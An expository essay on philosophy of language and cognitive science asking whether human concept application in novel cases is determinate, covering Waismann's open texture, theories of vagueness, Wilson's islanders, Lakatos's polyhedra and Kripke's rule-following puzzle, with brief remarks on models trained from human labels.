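# Whether Humans Extend Concepts Determinately in Novel Cases

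## What would count as a fact about how people extend a concept

People learn most words from a limited number of examples, then apply them to things they have never encountered. Philosophers have long asked whether anything settles those later applications in advance. Psychologists took up the question in the twentieth century by asking people to sort things into categories. Courts face it whenever a case arises that a statute's drafters did not foresee, and it has recently become a practical question for researchers who train computer models on human judgments.

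An olive grows on a tree and has flesh around a stone, which is enough for a botanist to call it a fruit, but few people would put one in a fruit salad. In *Concepts and Natural Language*, a survey of word meaning, the psychologist Hampton counts olives and tomatoes as borderline fruits. People who argue about whether an olive is a fruit usually know what olives are like.

The word "mother" raised a different kind of problem. Until doctors could move an egg from one woman to another, the woman who supplied the egg was always the woman who gave birth, so speakers had no reason to ask which role made her the mother. Egg donation and surrogacy separated the roles. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) borrow this example from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. Speakers had relied on an assumption that nobody had needed to state until it failed.

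The extension of a concept or word is the set of things it applies to, and to extend a concept is to apply it to a further thing. A novel case is a thing or situation unlike those from which a person or community learned the concept. In a borderline case, the concept neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The olive is a borderline case but not a novel one. The European sailors who first saw black swans in Australia faced a novel case and still called the birds swans.

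A case is determinate when something fixes whether the concept applies before anyone decides. *The Possibility of Partial Definition* (Soames, 2023) gives a stricter version, in which a thing belongs to a word's determinate extension when the rules of the language and the relevant facts about the world together guarantee that the word applies to it. Soames imagines islanders who coin the word "bluege" by pointing. Every blue object on the island counts as bluege, and objects of other colours do not. The island contains nothing of certain blue-green shades. Four barely distinguishable shades lie between one of these missing shades and the nearest bluege thing, and four more lie between it and the nearest green thing, which is not bluege. Someone who knew every relevant fact would have no better reason to apply the word to that shade than to withhold it. If the islanders later decided to apply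 it, their decision would not show that the word had applied before.

Some philosophers deny that there could be such a word. Michael Glanzberg, developing an argument of Michael Dummett's, holds that a speaker who asserts something aims at truth and either succeeds or fails, so no claim can have an undefined status. Soames replies that assertion requires knowledge. Nobody can know that the blue-green shade is bluege, because the facts support that claim no better than its opposite, so asserting it is a mistake even if one declines to call it untrue.

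### Five candidates for "the human answer"

If someone asks for "the human answer" about olives, the phrase could refer to at least five things, which are easy to confuse.

A single response, meaning what one person says on one occasion, is the easiest candidate fact to obtain. Tiredness or a noisy room may affect it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), a statistical study of how people label training data, therefore treats each recorded label as an imperfect measurement of something more stable.

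A person's stable disposition is a steadier candidate. It is what she would say about olives if asked under given conditions, whether or not anyone ever asks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* opens its discussion with a 1902 passage in which Charles Sanders Peirce defined vagueness with dispositions in mind. He called a proposition vague when the speaker's own habits of language leave it uncertain whether he would have counted some possible situations as allowed or excluded, had he thought of them. A disposition can also be a matter of odds. If a person steadily tends to say "yes" six times in ten, the odds are fixed, but nothing fixes which answer she gives on a particular occasion.

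A community's answer can mean the majority verdict or the whole spread of verdicts. The majority verdict alone doesn't distinguish a 51 to 49 split from a 95 to 5 split. The mathematician Émile Borel preferred the spread. According to Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, Borel thought in 1907 that asking whether some grains make a heap was "badly put" if one insists on a yes or no, and he proposed a smooth curve of probabilities instead. Speakers are unreliable judges of the spread in their own community. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population, and found that people tend to believe, wrongly, that others share theirs.

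Another candidate is the settled answer, which people would reach after more information, reflection or an agreed procedure. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) recruited 316 online workers and put them in groups of three, each with one dissenter, to discuss how to classify short texts. Some groups judged whether a product review was sarcastic, and others whether a sentence expressed that a person had lived or died in a certain place. A disagreement counted as resolved only if every remaining member ended with the same label, and members could also answer "irresolvable". Groups resolved fewer disagreements when their members attributed them to a fuzzy definition, contradictory evidence or the subjectivity of the case. They also resolved fewer when members contributed equally than when one person did most of the writing. This last result calls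 for caution, since a group may converge because one member keeps arguing.

An agreed procedure can settle a case more firmly than discussion does. In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, Verheyen, White and Égré give the example of Pluto, which stopped being a planet in 2006 when the International Astronomical Union adopted a criterion that Pluto does not meet. Astronomers have had an answer ever since. It is harder to say whether they had one in 2005, because that depends on whether the procedure would have produced the same result with a different agenda or different participants.

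The last candidate is an independent fact, one that holds whatever anyone says. It is most plausible for words such as "gold" or "water", which many philosophers take to refer to whatever real kind of stuff the samples are made of. Ordinary speakers seem to believe in such facts to some extent. The psychologist Charles Kalish asked people to imagine two zoo visitors who disagree about what kind of creature is in a cage, and to say whether a matter of fact decides between them or both could be right. Hampton reports that people tended to treat questions about biological kinds as matters of fact and questions about artifacts as matters of opinion, though a substantial minority treated even the biological questions as possibly matters of opinion. These answers are evidence about what people believe, but they don't show that such facts exist.

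### Settled in one sense, open in another

The people of a village without a chemist might all agree, every time, that a lump of iron pyrites is gold. Their individual dispositions and the community's answer would both be determinate, but if "gold" refers to a chemical element, they would all be wrong.

In John Locke's story of the prince and the cobbler, the two men wake up with each other's memories. Locke held that they had switched bodies, while materialists held that they had switched psychologies. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents W. V. O. Quine's view, both answers fit everything speakers had previously said about "same person", because sameness of body and sameness of memory had gone together in every case anyone had met. If Quine is right, past usage left the case open, but Locke was still firmly disposed to give one answer. Asking him would therefore have produced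 a clear answer that the shared language did not supply.

A community's overall pattern of answers can also be stable when its members have no settled views. If every resident of a town answered the olive question by something like a mental coin toss, the percentage giving each answer would be nearly the same every week. A pollster could predict that percentage closely without being able to predict what any one resident would say.

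### Four reasons for disagreement

When people disagree about whether a word applies, they may simply lack facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese, but who can make progress by calculating his body mass index. The boy is a borderline case only relative to a method of inquiry. An absolute borderline case is one that no possible inquiry could settle. People can easily declare a case absolute too soon. For example, a snake's tail begins where the rib cage stops, although the question of where it begins sounds unanswerable.

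Ambiguity is a second source of disagreement. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, use the term for cases where people apply different criteria. For example, someone who thinks of sport as physical exertion will rate hiking above darts, while someone who thinks of rules and competition will rate darts above hiking. To detect ambiguity, Verheyen and Storms looked for such reversals in the yes-or-no judgments of 250 psychology students on eight categories of 24 items each. Some authors call the same thing a kind of vagueness.

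Two people who agree that exertion is what matters may still disagree about hiking, because one requires more exertion than the other. This is vagueness, the lack of a sharp boundary along a known scale. The classic example is the paradox of the heap, which the Greeks traced to Eubulides of Miletus. Égré states it as three judgments: ten thousand grains make a heap, adding or removing one grain never changes whether a collection is a heap, and one grain does not make a heap. Each looks true, but the first two contradict the third, because they imply that removing 9,999 grains one at a time would still leave a heap.

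In standard logic, anyone who rejects the middle judgment must accept that some particular grain makes the difference. Epistemicists accept this and hold that nobody can find the boundary. Timothy Williamson adds that its position depends on how a great many speakers use the word, in a way that is very hard to trace. Critics doubt that such rough usage could pick out a single grain. Supervaluationists hold that a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. On this view, there is a smallest heap, but no particular number of grains is the smallest that makes a heap. Critics complain that the second claim withdraws the first. Others assign degrees of truth between 0 and 1, so that each grain removed makes "this is a heap" slightly less true. Mark Sainsbury objected that this approach, which was meant to remove sharp lines, adds more of them.

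Whether a concept applies determinately in a borderline case depends on which theory of vagueness is right. Epistemicists hold that there is an independent fact about whether any given pile of sand is a heap, but that no survey of speakers could reveal where the boundary lies. Supervaluationists deny that there is such a fact when the pile is a borderline case.

The remaining reason for disagreement is open texture, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's term for the ever-present possibility that an unforeseen case will leave a concept's application unsettled. Shapiro and Roberts contrast it with ordinary vagueness, which a careful speaker could address in advance. Someone can propose a cut-off for "tall", say 1.835 metres for a man, because everybody knows that the vagueness concerns height, but nobody in 1900 could have drawn up a similar rule for "mother" without first imagining egg donation.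 Once the case arises, a community can rule one way or the other, let the word take on more than one sense, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

A single dispute can have several of these sources. Two people arguing over whether darts is a sport may be using different criteria and also be misinformed about how tiring darts is. Information removes the ignorance, and asking people what they mean often removes the ambiguity. Vagueness and open texture can still remain, and then people have to decide whether to count darts as a sport.

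### What a 60–40 split leaves out

Suppose 60 per cent of a group say a tomato is a fruit and 40 per cent say it is not. Hampton points out that this could happen because 60 per cent firmly believe it and 40 per cent firmly deny it, in which case the group disagrees but no individual wavers. It could also happen because each person's judgment about tomatoes is probabilistic.

Asking everyone the same question again distinguishes the two possibilities. If everyone holds a fixed view, they will all repeat their answer. If everyone answers at random, with a 0.6 probability of "yes" each time, the chance of two yeses is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and of two noes 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so on average 52 per cent will repeat their answer. A group with some people of each kind will fall between 52 and 100 per cent.

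| Make-up of the group | Say "yes" | Repeat their own answer | Two different people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a fixed view | 60% | 100% | 52% |
| Half always say "yes", 30% always say "no", 20% toss a coin | 60% | 90% | 52% |
| Everyone says "yes" with probability 0.6 | 60% | 52% | 52% |

The right-hand column gives the chance that two people picked at random from a large group agree, which is the same in every row. In the group that answers at random, a person is no more likely to agree with her own earlier answer than with a stranger's. Let *p* be one person's probability of saying "yes", and let *v* be the variance of *p* across the group, which measures how much people's tendencies differ. When *p* averages 0.6, the share who repeat their answer is 0.52 + 2*v*. Repeating the question therefore measures how much of the split comes from lasting differences between people,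 which a single round of questions cannot do.

The arithmetic assumes that people answer afresh each time, but they may remember their earlier answers or change their minds for good reasons. The two extremes are still far enough apart for the method to be useful. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked thirty students the same category questions in two sessions. The students often contradicted their earlier answers on the in-between items, which rules out a population in which everyone has fixed views.

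Chew and colleagues build the same distinction into their model of labelling. They write the answer that person *i* believes correct for item *j* as μ<sub>ij</sub> = μ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>ij</sub>, where μ<sub>j</sub> is the interpretation the population shares and δ<sub>ij</sub> is that person's stable departure from it. The label the person gives also depends on the item's difficulty, the person's general labelling habits and momentary noise. With one label per person, an analyst cannot tell a stable departure from momentary noise, but researchers usually have only one. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, observes that the main lines of work on annotator disagreement compare different people at one point in time.

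### Why a learned model raises the question

A model that learns from labelled examples is in much the same position as a newcomer to Soames's island. The objects the newcomer has seen fit both a rule that counts the blue-green shade as bluege and a rule that does not. Any finite set of examples fits many generalizations, which differ on cases outside the set. Égré describes this difficulty in image classifiers, which assign each new picture a probability for every category and normally choose the most probable one. Sometimes two categories score almost equally. In other cases, even the best score is very low because the picture resembles nothing in the training set, and Égré identifies this with the problem of open texture.

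An instruction to prefer the generalization that matches the human one assumes that there is a human one. In the tomato example, a model that always answers "yes" matches 60 per cent of the labels, whether people have fixed views or answer at random. If each person has a fixed view, a model given each person's identity and previous answers could get every label right, but if everyone answers at random with the same odds, no model can do better than 60 per cent on average.

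## The argument that concepts are open to unforeseen cases

Friedrich Waismann arrived at the idea of open texture through a dispute about evidence. He had belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists in the 1920s and 1930s, many of whom held that a statement about the world has meaning only if observation could show whether it is true. In *Verifiability*, a 1945 London symposium paper, Waismann replied that no set of observations conclusively establishes even a plain statement about a cat, because nobody has defined or could define "cat" for every situation. He called this *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. William Kneale, also a philosopher, suggested the English phrase "open texture" to him, according to Ogleznev's *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (2022).

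### From the giant cat to the unfinished definition

The argument has six steps.

1. Someone says that there is a cat next door, goes to look, and sees one. She could also touch it, pat it and make it purr, and after each check she could think of another.
2. The creature might pass all her checks and then do something no cat has ever done. Waismann imagines it growing to a gigantic size, or coming back to life after death.
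3. She could then call it a member of a new species, or a cat with extraordinary properties. Nothing in the way people have used the word "cat" favours one description over the other.
4. The word leaves her without an answer because people limit a concept only where they have needed to. They distinguish gold from certain other metals, for example, and stop there. Most empirical concepts, Waismann wrote, are "not delimited in all possible directions".
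5. A new clause in the definition deals with the case that prompted it and leaves other directions open. However much one has said about a physical thing, one can always add a further detail, so there is always another respect in which a new case might be strange.
6. The definition therefore stays open to correction, and no finite set of checks conclusively verifies that the creature is a cat.

Waismann also imagined a friend who vanishes as one goes to shake his hand, and a being that looks, speaks and behaves like a man but is only about nine inches tall. His most surprising example is gold, because chemists could identify it by the characteristic lines of its spectrum and its definition looked complete. He asked what people would say about a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new sort of radiation. He answered the complaint that such things do not happen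 by saying that they might, which was enough for his argument.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth step. Suppose a zoologist tries to close the definition of "cat" by adding that a cat is never more than a metre tall. That excludes the giant but not the cat that revives after death. She can add that a cat dies only once, but someone will then describe a cat that becomes transparent at night. A catch-all clause, under which anything that differs from all known cats is not a cat, would exclude too much, because every kitten differs from all earlier cats in some way. The clause has to exclude only creatures that differ in some important way. Applying it to the giant would require people to decide whether growing to a gigantic size is an important difference, which they could not do when they met the giant.

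A definition is also no more precise than the least precise term in it, a point Shapiro and Roberts draw from Waismann's later papers on analytic truth (truth in virtue of meaning). The zoologist's new clause, for example, uses the word "dies", and doctors have had to revise their criteria for death.

### Open texture and vagueness

Waismann called a word vague if people use it in a fluctuating way, as they do "heap" and "pink". People may use "gold" steadily, but if the radiating metal turned up, some might call it gold while others refused, and usage would begin to fluctuate. Waismann therefore described open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness, and said that more accurate rules can remove vagueness but not open texture.

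*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025) objects to *Verifiability*'s treatment of vagueness as fluctuating use and of open texture as the possibility of vagueness. One might object to the first because everyone could say "yes" to the same shades of pink, "no" to the same others, and be unsure about the same ones in between. Usage would then be steady, yet "pink" would still have no sharp boundary. One might object to the second because a community could agree at once on what to call the radiating metal, in which case the term's open texture would never lead to fluctuating use.

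Later philosophers usually define open texture as the possibility of a case that neither established use nor the facts would settle, without mentioning fluctuation. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, admits that this definition may not separate open texture from vagueness, since on some theories a borderline heap also meets it. He adds that cases of open texture typically come "out of the blue". This difference in how the cases arise may be the only firm one between open texture and vagueness.

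H. L. A. Hart adopted the phrase "open texture" in legal philosophy in 1961 and cited Waismann, but Thornton (2023) argues in *Closing In on Open Texture* that Hart meant something closer to ordinary vagueness in the law.

### The chair that disappears

Waismann's vanishing friend closely resembles an example of Ludwig Wittgenstein's. In section 80 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, a man says "There is a chair", goes to fetch it, and sees it disappear. He concludes it was an illusion. A few moments later he can see and touch it again, so he decides the chair was there after all and its disappearance was the illusion. Then it disappears again, or seems to. Wittgenstein asks whether we have rules ready for deciding if such a thing may still count as a chair, and whether we miss them when we use the word.

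Waismann published before the *Investigations* appeared in 1953, but he had seen drafts of it and had heard Wittgenstein present related ideas. For some years the two men had planned a book together. Wittgenstein drew a more relaxed conclusion from the example, that "chair" is a perfectly good word even without rules for every possible application. In section 76 he wrote that if someone drew a sharp boundary around one of his concepts, he could not acknowledge it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one at all. If that is right, people who sharpen a concept are not discovering a boundary that was already there.

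Shawver, in *Aphorism 76-80 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, compares the situation in these remarks to knowing that it is 62 degrees Fahrenheit outside without knowing whether to call that cold, which shows that someone can have all the relevant information and still have no answer. But her example is a case of ordinary vagueness, because 62 degrees lies on a familiar scale, while the disappearing chair does not lie partway along any scale between chairs and other things.

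### Not knowing the answer and there being none

The most serious complaint in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* is that Waismann does not properly separate points about knowledge from points about meaning. He writes of certainty, verification and doubt. But a woman who doubts whether the creature next door is a cat may only lack information that a blood test might supply, in which case her doubt would not show that the concept of a cat has a gap.

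One can repair the examples by removing the ignorance. Suppose biologists study the giant for years and establish that its parents were ordinary cats, that its genome is normal, and that an unfamiliar process in its cells made it grow. If people who know all this still find that nothing settles whether it is a cat, the remaining question is about the concept. Shapiro and Roberts recommend reading Waismann this way, with little emphasis on his talk of verification.

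Ogleznev resists separating the two topics so completely. He points out that Waismann traced incomplete verification to incomplete definition, and incomplete definition to the fact that no empirical description is ever complete. On this account, open texture explains why conclusive verification is impossible. But the fact that people cannot verify a statement by inspection is not evidence that its concepts have gaps, as one of Waismann's own examples shows. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody can verify it by checking the even numbers one by one, because there are infinitely many, yet "even" and "prime" have no open texture.

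Philosophers who think that "gold" refers to whatever inner constitution the original samples had can make the same complaint about Waismann's radiating metal. In their view, chemists might be wrong about what gold is, but there is still a right answer. Schloeder, in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, replies that this underrates the example, because Waismann was describing a discovery that leaves scientists without an answer but doesn't refute their theory. The theory of atomic numbers could remain the correct theory of chemical properties while the new substance differed from all known gold in some respect that the theory was never meant to cover. Chemists would then have no mistake to correct, but they would still have to decide what to call the substance.

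Shapiro and Roberts take no position on whether nature is already divided into kinds, but they doubt that such a division would settle how concepts apply in every new case. They ask who is supposed to have intended a given word to name a natural kind, and whether anything in the language marks such words out. They also note that people classify things for different purposes. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist has reason to group them with oranges. Even biologists don't need categories that cover every conceivable animal, because they are concerned only with creatures on this planet or with similar evolutionary histories.

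### The islanders and the aeroplane

The woman in Waismann's story is at a loss for words when the cat grows, but the American philosopher Mark Wilson described people who always have a word ready. In his 1982 article *Predicate Meets Property*, the inhabitants of an isolated island, who have never seen an aeroplane, use the word "bird" much as English speakers do. In one version, they watch a plane come down from the sky, call it a great silver bird, and go on to count aeroplanes as birds. In the other, the plane crashes unseen in the forest. The islanders find it months later with the stranded crew camped around it, call it a great silver house, and would deny that it is a bird.

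The two versions are identical until the plane arrives. In both, the islanders have used "bird" for the same animals and have the same habits of speech. Whether or not they call the plane a bird, they think they are using the word as they always have.

Waismann had argued that past use can leave a choice open. Wilson's story adds that a community can make the choice without noticing, and that an accident in the order of events can determine what it chooses. This complicates any attempt to settle new cases by asking what people would say. In either version of the story, the islanders are disposed to give a confident answer about the plane. But nobody could have stated in advance what they would say about aeroplanes in general without specifying how they would encounter one.

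An obvious reply is that the islanders are badly informed. Those who see the plane in the air don't know that it has an engine and seats, and those who find the wreck may not know that it ever flew. If both groups would classify planes the same way once they had learned all about them, then the order of events would affect only their first guesses. Order matters more deeply only if the groups keep their early classifications after learning more. They might well do so, since people who have called planes birds for a generation have little reason to stop when they learn about engines. But Wilson invented the islanders, so his story cannot establish how often real communities behave like them.

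One could also object that in the version where aeroplanes become birds, the word acquires a new meaning. Waismann gave a reason to distrust this objection in one of his later papers. He asked whether the word "time" changed its meaning when people first learned to measure time, and concluded that because no precise rules had governed the word, to ask this was "to operate with too blurred an expression". The islanders' "bird" seems to be in the same position, since nothing in their earlier practice determines whether calling a plane a bird continues the old use or begins a new one.

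### Whether mathematics is closed

Waismann did not think mathematical concepts were open to unforeseen cases. He wrote that if he describes a triangle by giving the lengths of its three sides, the description is complete, and nobody can add anything that it does not already include or rule out. No description of a cat is complete in that way. Shapiro thinks Waismann's exemption for mathematics is too broad, even for triangles. In a curved space, especially one whose curvature varies, it may be unclear what counts as a straight line and therefore which three-sided figures are triangles. "Euclidean triangle" is a better candidate for a closed concept.

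His main historical example is "polyhedron", which he takes from Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* (1976). The book is a classroom dialogue that loosely follows the history of Leonhard Euler's conjecture that any polyhedron with *V* vertices, *E* edges and *F* faces satisfies *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. A cube, for example, has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

The teacher in the dialogue offers a proof that treats the solid as hollow, with a surface of thin rubber. The teacher cuts out one face, stretches the rest flat, and draws lines across the remaining faces until they are all triangles. Each line adds one edge and one face, so *V* − *E* + *F* does not change. The teacher then removes the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a vertex and a face, so again the total does not change. The last triangle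 has three vertices, three edges and one face, which makes 1, and restoring the face that was cut out at the start makes 2.

The students respond with solids that do not fit.

| Solid | Vertices | Edges | Faces | *V* − *E* + *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped dent in one face | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
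| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |

Each of these breaks a step the teacher took for granted. The picture frame will not stretch flat when a face is removed. The dented cube has one face shaped like a square ring, and a line drawn from the ring's inner boundary to its outer boundary adds an edge without dividing the face in two.

Some students call these solids monsters and deny that they are polyhedra. Others restrict the theorem to convex, "simple" polyhedra, which excludes some concave ones for which the equation also holds. Still others accept the counterexamples and look for a more general theorem that covers solids whether or not they satisfy Euler's equation. The class also considers defining a polyhedron as any figure on which the teacher's proof works, but quickly gives that up because it would turn the theorem into a stipulation.

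Shapiro concludes that before these cases came up, it was not determinate whether a picture frame is a polyhedron. A critic might answer that it always was one, and that the people who denied this were only trying to save a beautiful theorem. The disagreement alone does not decide between these views, particularly since Lakatos tidied up the history for his dialogue. Shapiro's better evidence is that earlier mathematicians surely required a polyhedron to have flat polygonal faces but had never settled what else it needed. Euclid proved a good deal about polyhedra without settling this. He defined a solid as something with length, breadth and depth, but made no mathematical use of the definition.

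Computability has a shorter history and a clearer resolution. In the early 1930s, mathematicians had an informal idea of a computable function as one whose values a person can work out by following a fixed procedure. Shapiro argues that this idea left at least two questions open. One was whether practical limits count. Some functions have a procedure that would eventually produce the right value, but the calculation would need more particles than the universe contains, even for inputs as small as 5 and 5. Some mathematicians denied that such functions were computable.

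The informal idea also left open how to treat partial functions, which have no value for some inputs. On the modern definition, a partial function is computable if some procedure gives the right value wherever there is one and gives no output elsewhere, typically because it runs forever. The philosophers Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley think this is a mistake, and that the procedure should also register when there is no value. The two definitions give different results for a function that has the value 1 for every computer program that eventually stops and no value for programs that never stop. This function is computable on the modern definition, since one can run the program and write "1" if it stops, but not on Oliver and Smiley's, because Alan Turing proved that no procedure can identify all the programs that run forever.

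Shapiro holds that nothing mathematicians had said or done by the 1930s favoured either definition. The modern one prevailed because it was fruitful. For instance, it lets mathematicians list all the computable partial functions. Given any list of functions that always have values, one can build a function missing from the list by making it differ from the first function on input 1, from the second on input 2, and so on. This construction doesn't rule out a complete list of partial functions, because the new function may have no value at the input where it was supposed to differ.

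Shapiro calls the resulting concept "arguably" closed. The counterexamples to Euler's conjecture led mathematicians to treat polyhedra in several different ways, whereas in computability one definition became generally accepted. Both concepts eventually received rigorous definitions that appear to leave no gaps. Waismann was therefore right that mathematical concepts can be closed, but wrong to suppose that they all start out that way. Shapiro suspects that open texture has historically been more common than not in mathematics.

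Vecht (2020) similarly argues in *Open texture clarified* that all concepts are open-textured except mathematical ones with algebraic definitions. Late in Lakatos's book, a character proposes defining a polyhedron in roughly this way, as any collection of things called vertices, edges and faces that stand in certain relations to one another. Such a definition closes the concept by dropping every assumption about what the things are. A student who applies it to a block of wood still has to judge which parts of the block are its edges.

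Mathematicians have also met cases where their old principles gave conflicting answers. The even numbers are only some of the whole numbers, so by Euclid's principle that the whole is greater than the part, there should be fewer of them. Yet each whole number can be paired with its double, with none left over, which suggests that there are equally many. Georg Cantor kept the pairing principle and gave up Euclid's for infinite collections. According to Shapiro, Paolo Mancosu showed in 2009 that the reverse is also consistent, although the result is less elegant and rather ad hoc. Mathematicians had good reasons to follow Cantor, but they could have kept Euclid's principle without contradiction.

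### Rules that cover cases nobody imagined

Many philosophers explain the meaning of a sentence by stating the conditions under which it is true. Open texture is a problem for this approach because, if nothing settles whether the giant is a cat, then everybody understands the sentence "that is a cat" even though it seems to be neither true nor false. Margalit (1979), in *Open texture*, pointed out difficulties in fitting open texture into truth theories of meaning. Shapiro and Roberts reply that the difficulties come from assuming that a word's meaning and the facts together fix its extension in every conceivable circumstance. They suggest that theorists may make this assumption as a useful idealization but do not need it to explain how people understand each other. Soames's partially defined words, such as "bluege", show one way to drop the assumption.

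As Margalit summarizes it, Waismann's argument is that no set of rules can determine how an empirical word applies in all possible situations, because we cannot envisage them all. Another weakness of this argument is that a rule can settle cases its author never envisaged. "Longer than a metre" applies to submarines and giant squid, whether or not the people who introduced the metre had thought about either.

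To meet this objection, a defender of Waismann has to show that even such rules rest on assumptions that could fail. In his later papers, Waismann imagines three rods that people compare by laying them side by side in pairs. The first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first is always slightly shorter than the third. If objects behaved like this, two careful people using different measuring rods could disagree about which things were longer than a metre without either making a mistake. So even a rule of measurement could break down, but only if the world were very strange, whereas a new medical technique was enough to make it unclear how to apply "mother".

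Waismann's argument needed only one imaginable case for each word, but imagining cases does not show what proportion of real cases fall into a gap. Shapiro and Roberts call an expression precise if its extension is determinate in any possible situation, and clear if it is well enough defined in the situations where people use it. They think that natural languages contain very few precise expressions and that communication requires only clear ones. "Cat" could be clear every time anyone uses it, even if its meaning does not settle whether Waismann's giant is a cat.

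The argument also doesn't show which words are likely to cause trouble. If Vecht is right, "cat" and "mother" are both open-textured, and a philosopher in 1945 could have invented a puzzling case for either. Since then, doctors and judges have had to ask which of two women is a child's mother, but no one has had to ask whether an animal that grew to a gigantic size was still a cat.

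## What might settle a new case before anyone judges it

Someone who can add will get 125 for 68 + 57 even if she has never seen the problem before, and 125 seems to have been the right answer before she worked it out. In his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, the American philosopher Saul Kripke asked what made it right. Waismann had looked for cases in which people would not know what to say. Kripke argued that even in a case like this one, where everybody knows what to say, it is surprisingly hard to find anything that settles the answer.

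### Plus and quus, green and grue

Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, since nobody lives long enough to do more than a finite number of sums.) A sceptic tells her that she should answer 5. He agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but claims that she has never used "+" to mean addition. She has used it for a different function, "quus", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* defines in two clauses:

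- If *x* and *y* are both less than 57, *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*.
- Otherwise, *x* quus *y* = 5.

All the numbers she has added were below 57, so every correct answer she has given was correct for both functions. Both give 50 for 20 and 30, for instance. The sceptic insists that if she wants to go on using "+" as she always has, she should now answer 5.

Kripke had no doubt that the sceptic is wrong about her. But if the sceptic is wrong, some fact about the woman must make him wrong, and it is not obvious what that fact is, even though he allows her to remember everything she has ever done or thought. She might reply that she learned a method and not a list of answers. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the whole. The sceptic answers that she has only ever counted small heaps, so perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which gives 5 whenever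 one of the original heaps has 57 marbles or more. He can reinterpret any further rule she offers to explain "count" in the same way.

The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic. Nelson Goodman had earlier coined the word "grue" for a puzzle about prediction. Until a chosen date, say the start of 2100, green things count as grue, and from then on blue things do. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, and Goodman wanted to know why we expect emeralds in 2100 to be green. Kripke asked why the word "green" has meant green all this time and not grue. PhilPapers' *Kripkenstein on Meaning* mentions a rival he invented for "table". A "tabair" is any table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or any chair that is. If someone has never been to the Eiffel Tower, all their past uses of "table" fit tabairs as well as they fit tables.

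If nothing refutes the sceptic, nobody has ever meant anything by any word. Kripke called this conclusion "insane and intolerable", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). He proposed instead, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that we may properly say the woman means addition by "+" if her answers agree with ours often enough. This gives a community grounds for correcting her arithmetic, but it helps little with a case nobody has judged, because there are no answers yet for hers to agree with.

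Other philosophers think Kripke asked for too much. On their view, it is a basic fact that she means addition, and nobody can explain that fact in other terms. Kripke thought this reply desperate, though he conceded that it may be impossible to refute. The reply also does not answer the question about novel cases, since two people can agree that it is a basic fact that "cat" means cat and still disagree about whether Waismann's giant is a cat.

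A good reply to Kripke has to explain why 68 + 57 had an answer before anyone worked it out, but it doesn't have to show that every question has one in advance.

### What people would say

The woman has only used "+" with numbers below 57, but she is already disposed to answer in particular ways when the numbers are larger, much as a glass can be fragile before anything breaks it. Dispositionalists hold that such dispositions make it true that she means addition. A practical attraction of their view is that a researcher could find out what someone means by asking her enough questions.

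The sceptic can redefine quus so that it agrees with addition for all numbers small enough for a student to add in her lifetime, and gives 5 for anything larger. Her dispositions fit this function as well as they fit addition. Faced with two numbers a billion digits long, she would probably give neither answer, and might instead put her homework aside and complain that the problems are too hard, as Lewis (1983) suggests in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*.

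Dispositionalists may reply that the correct answer depends on what she would say under ideal conditions, with a longer life and a much bigger brain. Kripke answered that we have no idea what she would say then, since the bigger brain might drive her mad. Dispositionalists could specify that it would let her carry out her intentions for "+", but to know what she would say, we would already have to know whether she intends to add or to quadd.

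Simon Blackburn thought Kripke set a stricter standard for claims about what people would do than we set for claims about what glasses would do. We say that a glass would break if struck on a planet of Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian replied that a glass on Alpha Centauri could still be the same sort of glass, whereas a woman with a brain the size of the universe would no longer be human. She could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with that brain, but nobody takes this as a sign of her potential as a chess player.

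This part of the dispute matters less for cats and fruit than for arithmetic, because anyone can look at a picture of a giant cat and give an opinion. But mistakes are a problem for the view that dispositions fix meaning, whatever the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and so answers "28" when asked for 19 + 19. If her dispositions fix what she means, she has not made a mistake, because she means some other function for which 28 is the right answer.

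Jared Warren tried to solve this problem in 2020 by counting only the answers people give in normal conditions, when they are clear-headed rather than drunk, exhausted or drugged. Someone means addition if, in those conditions, the proportion of her answers that are wrong approaches zero as the number of questions grows. The definition of "normal" doesn't mention meaning, so the account doesn't obviously assume what it is supposed to explain. But critics point out that a clear-headed person who reliably gives the sum might still mean quus and be reliably wrong, and that the only way to exclude this seems to be to add that she means addition. Warren could reply that this isn't a real possibility, because meaning addition just is reliably giving the sum when clear-headed.

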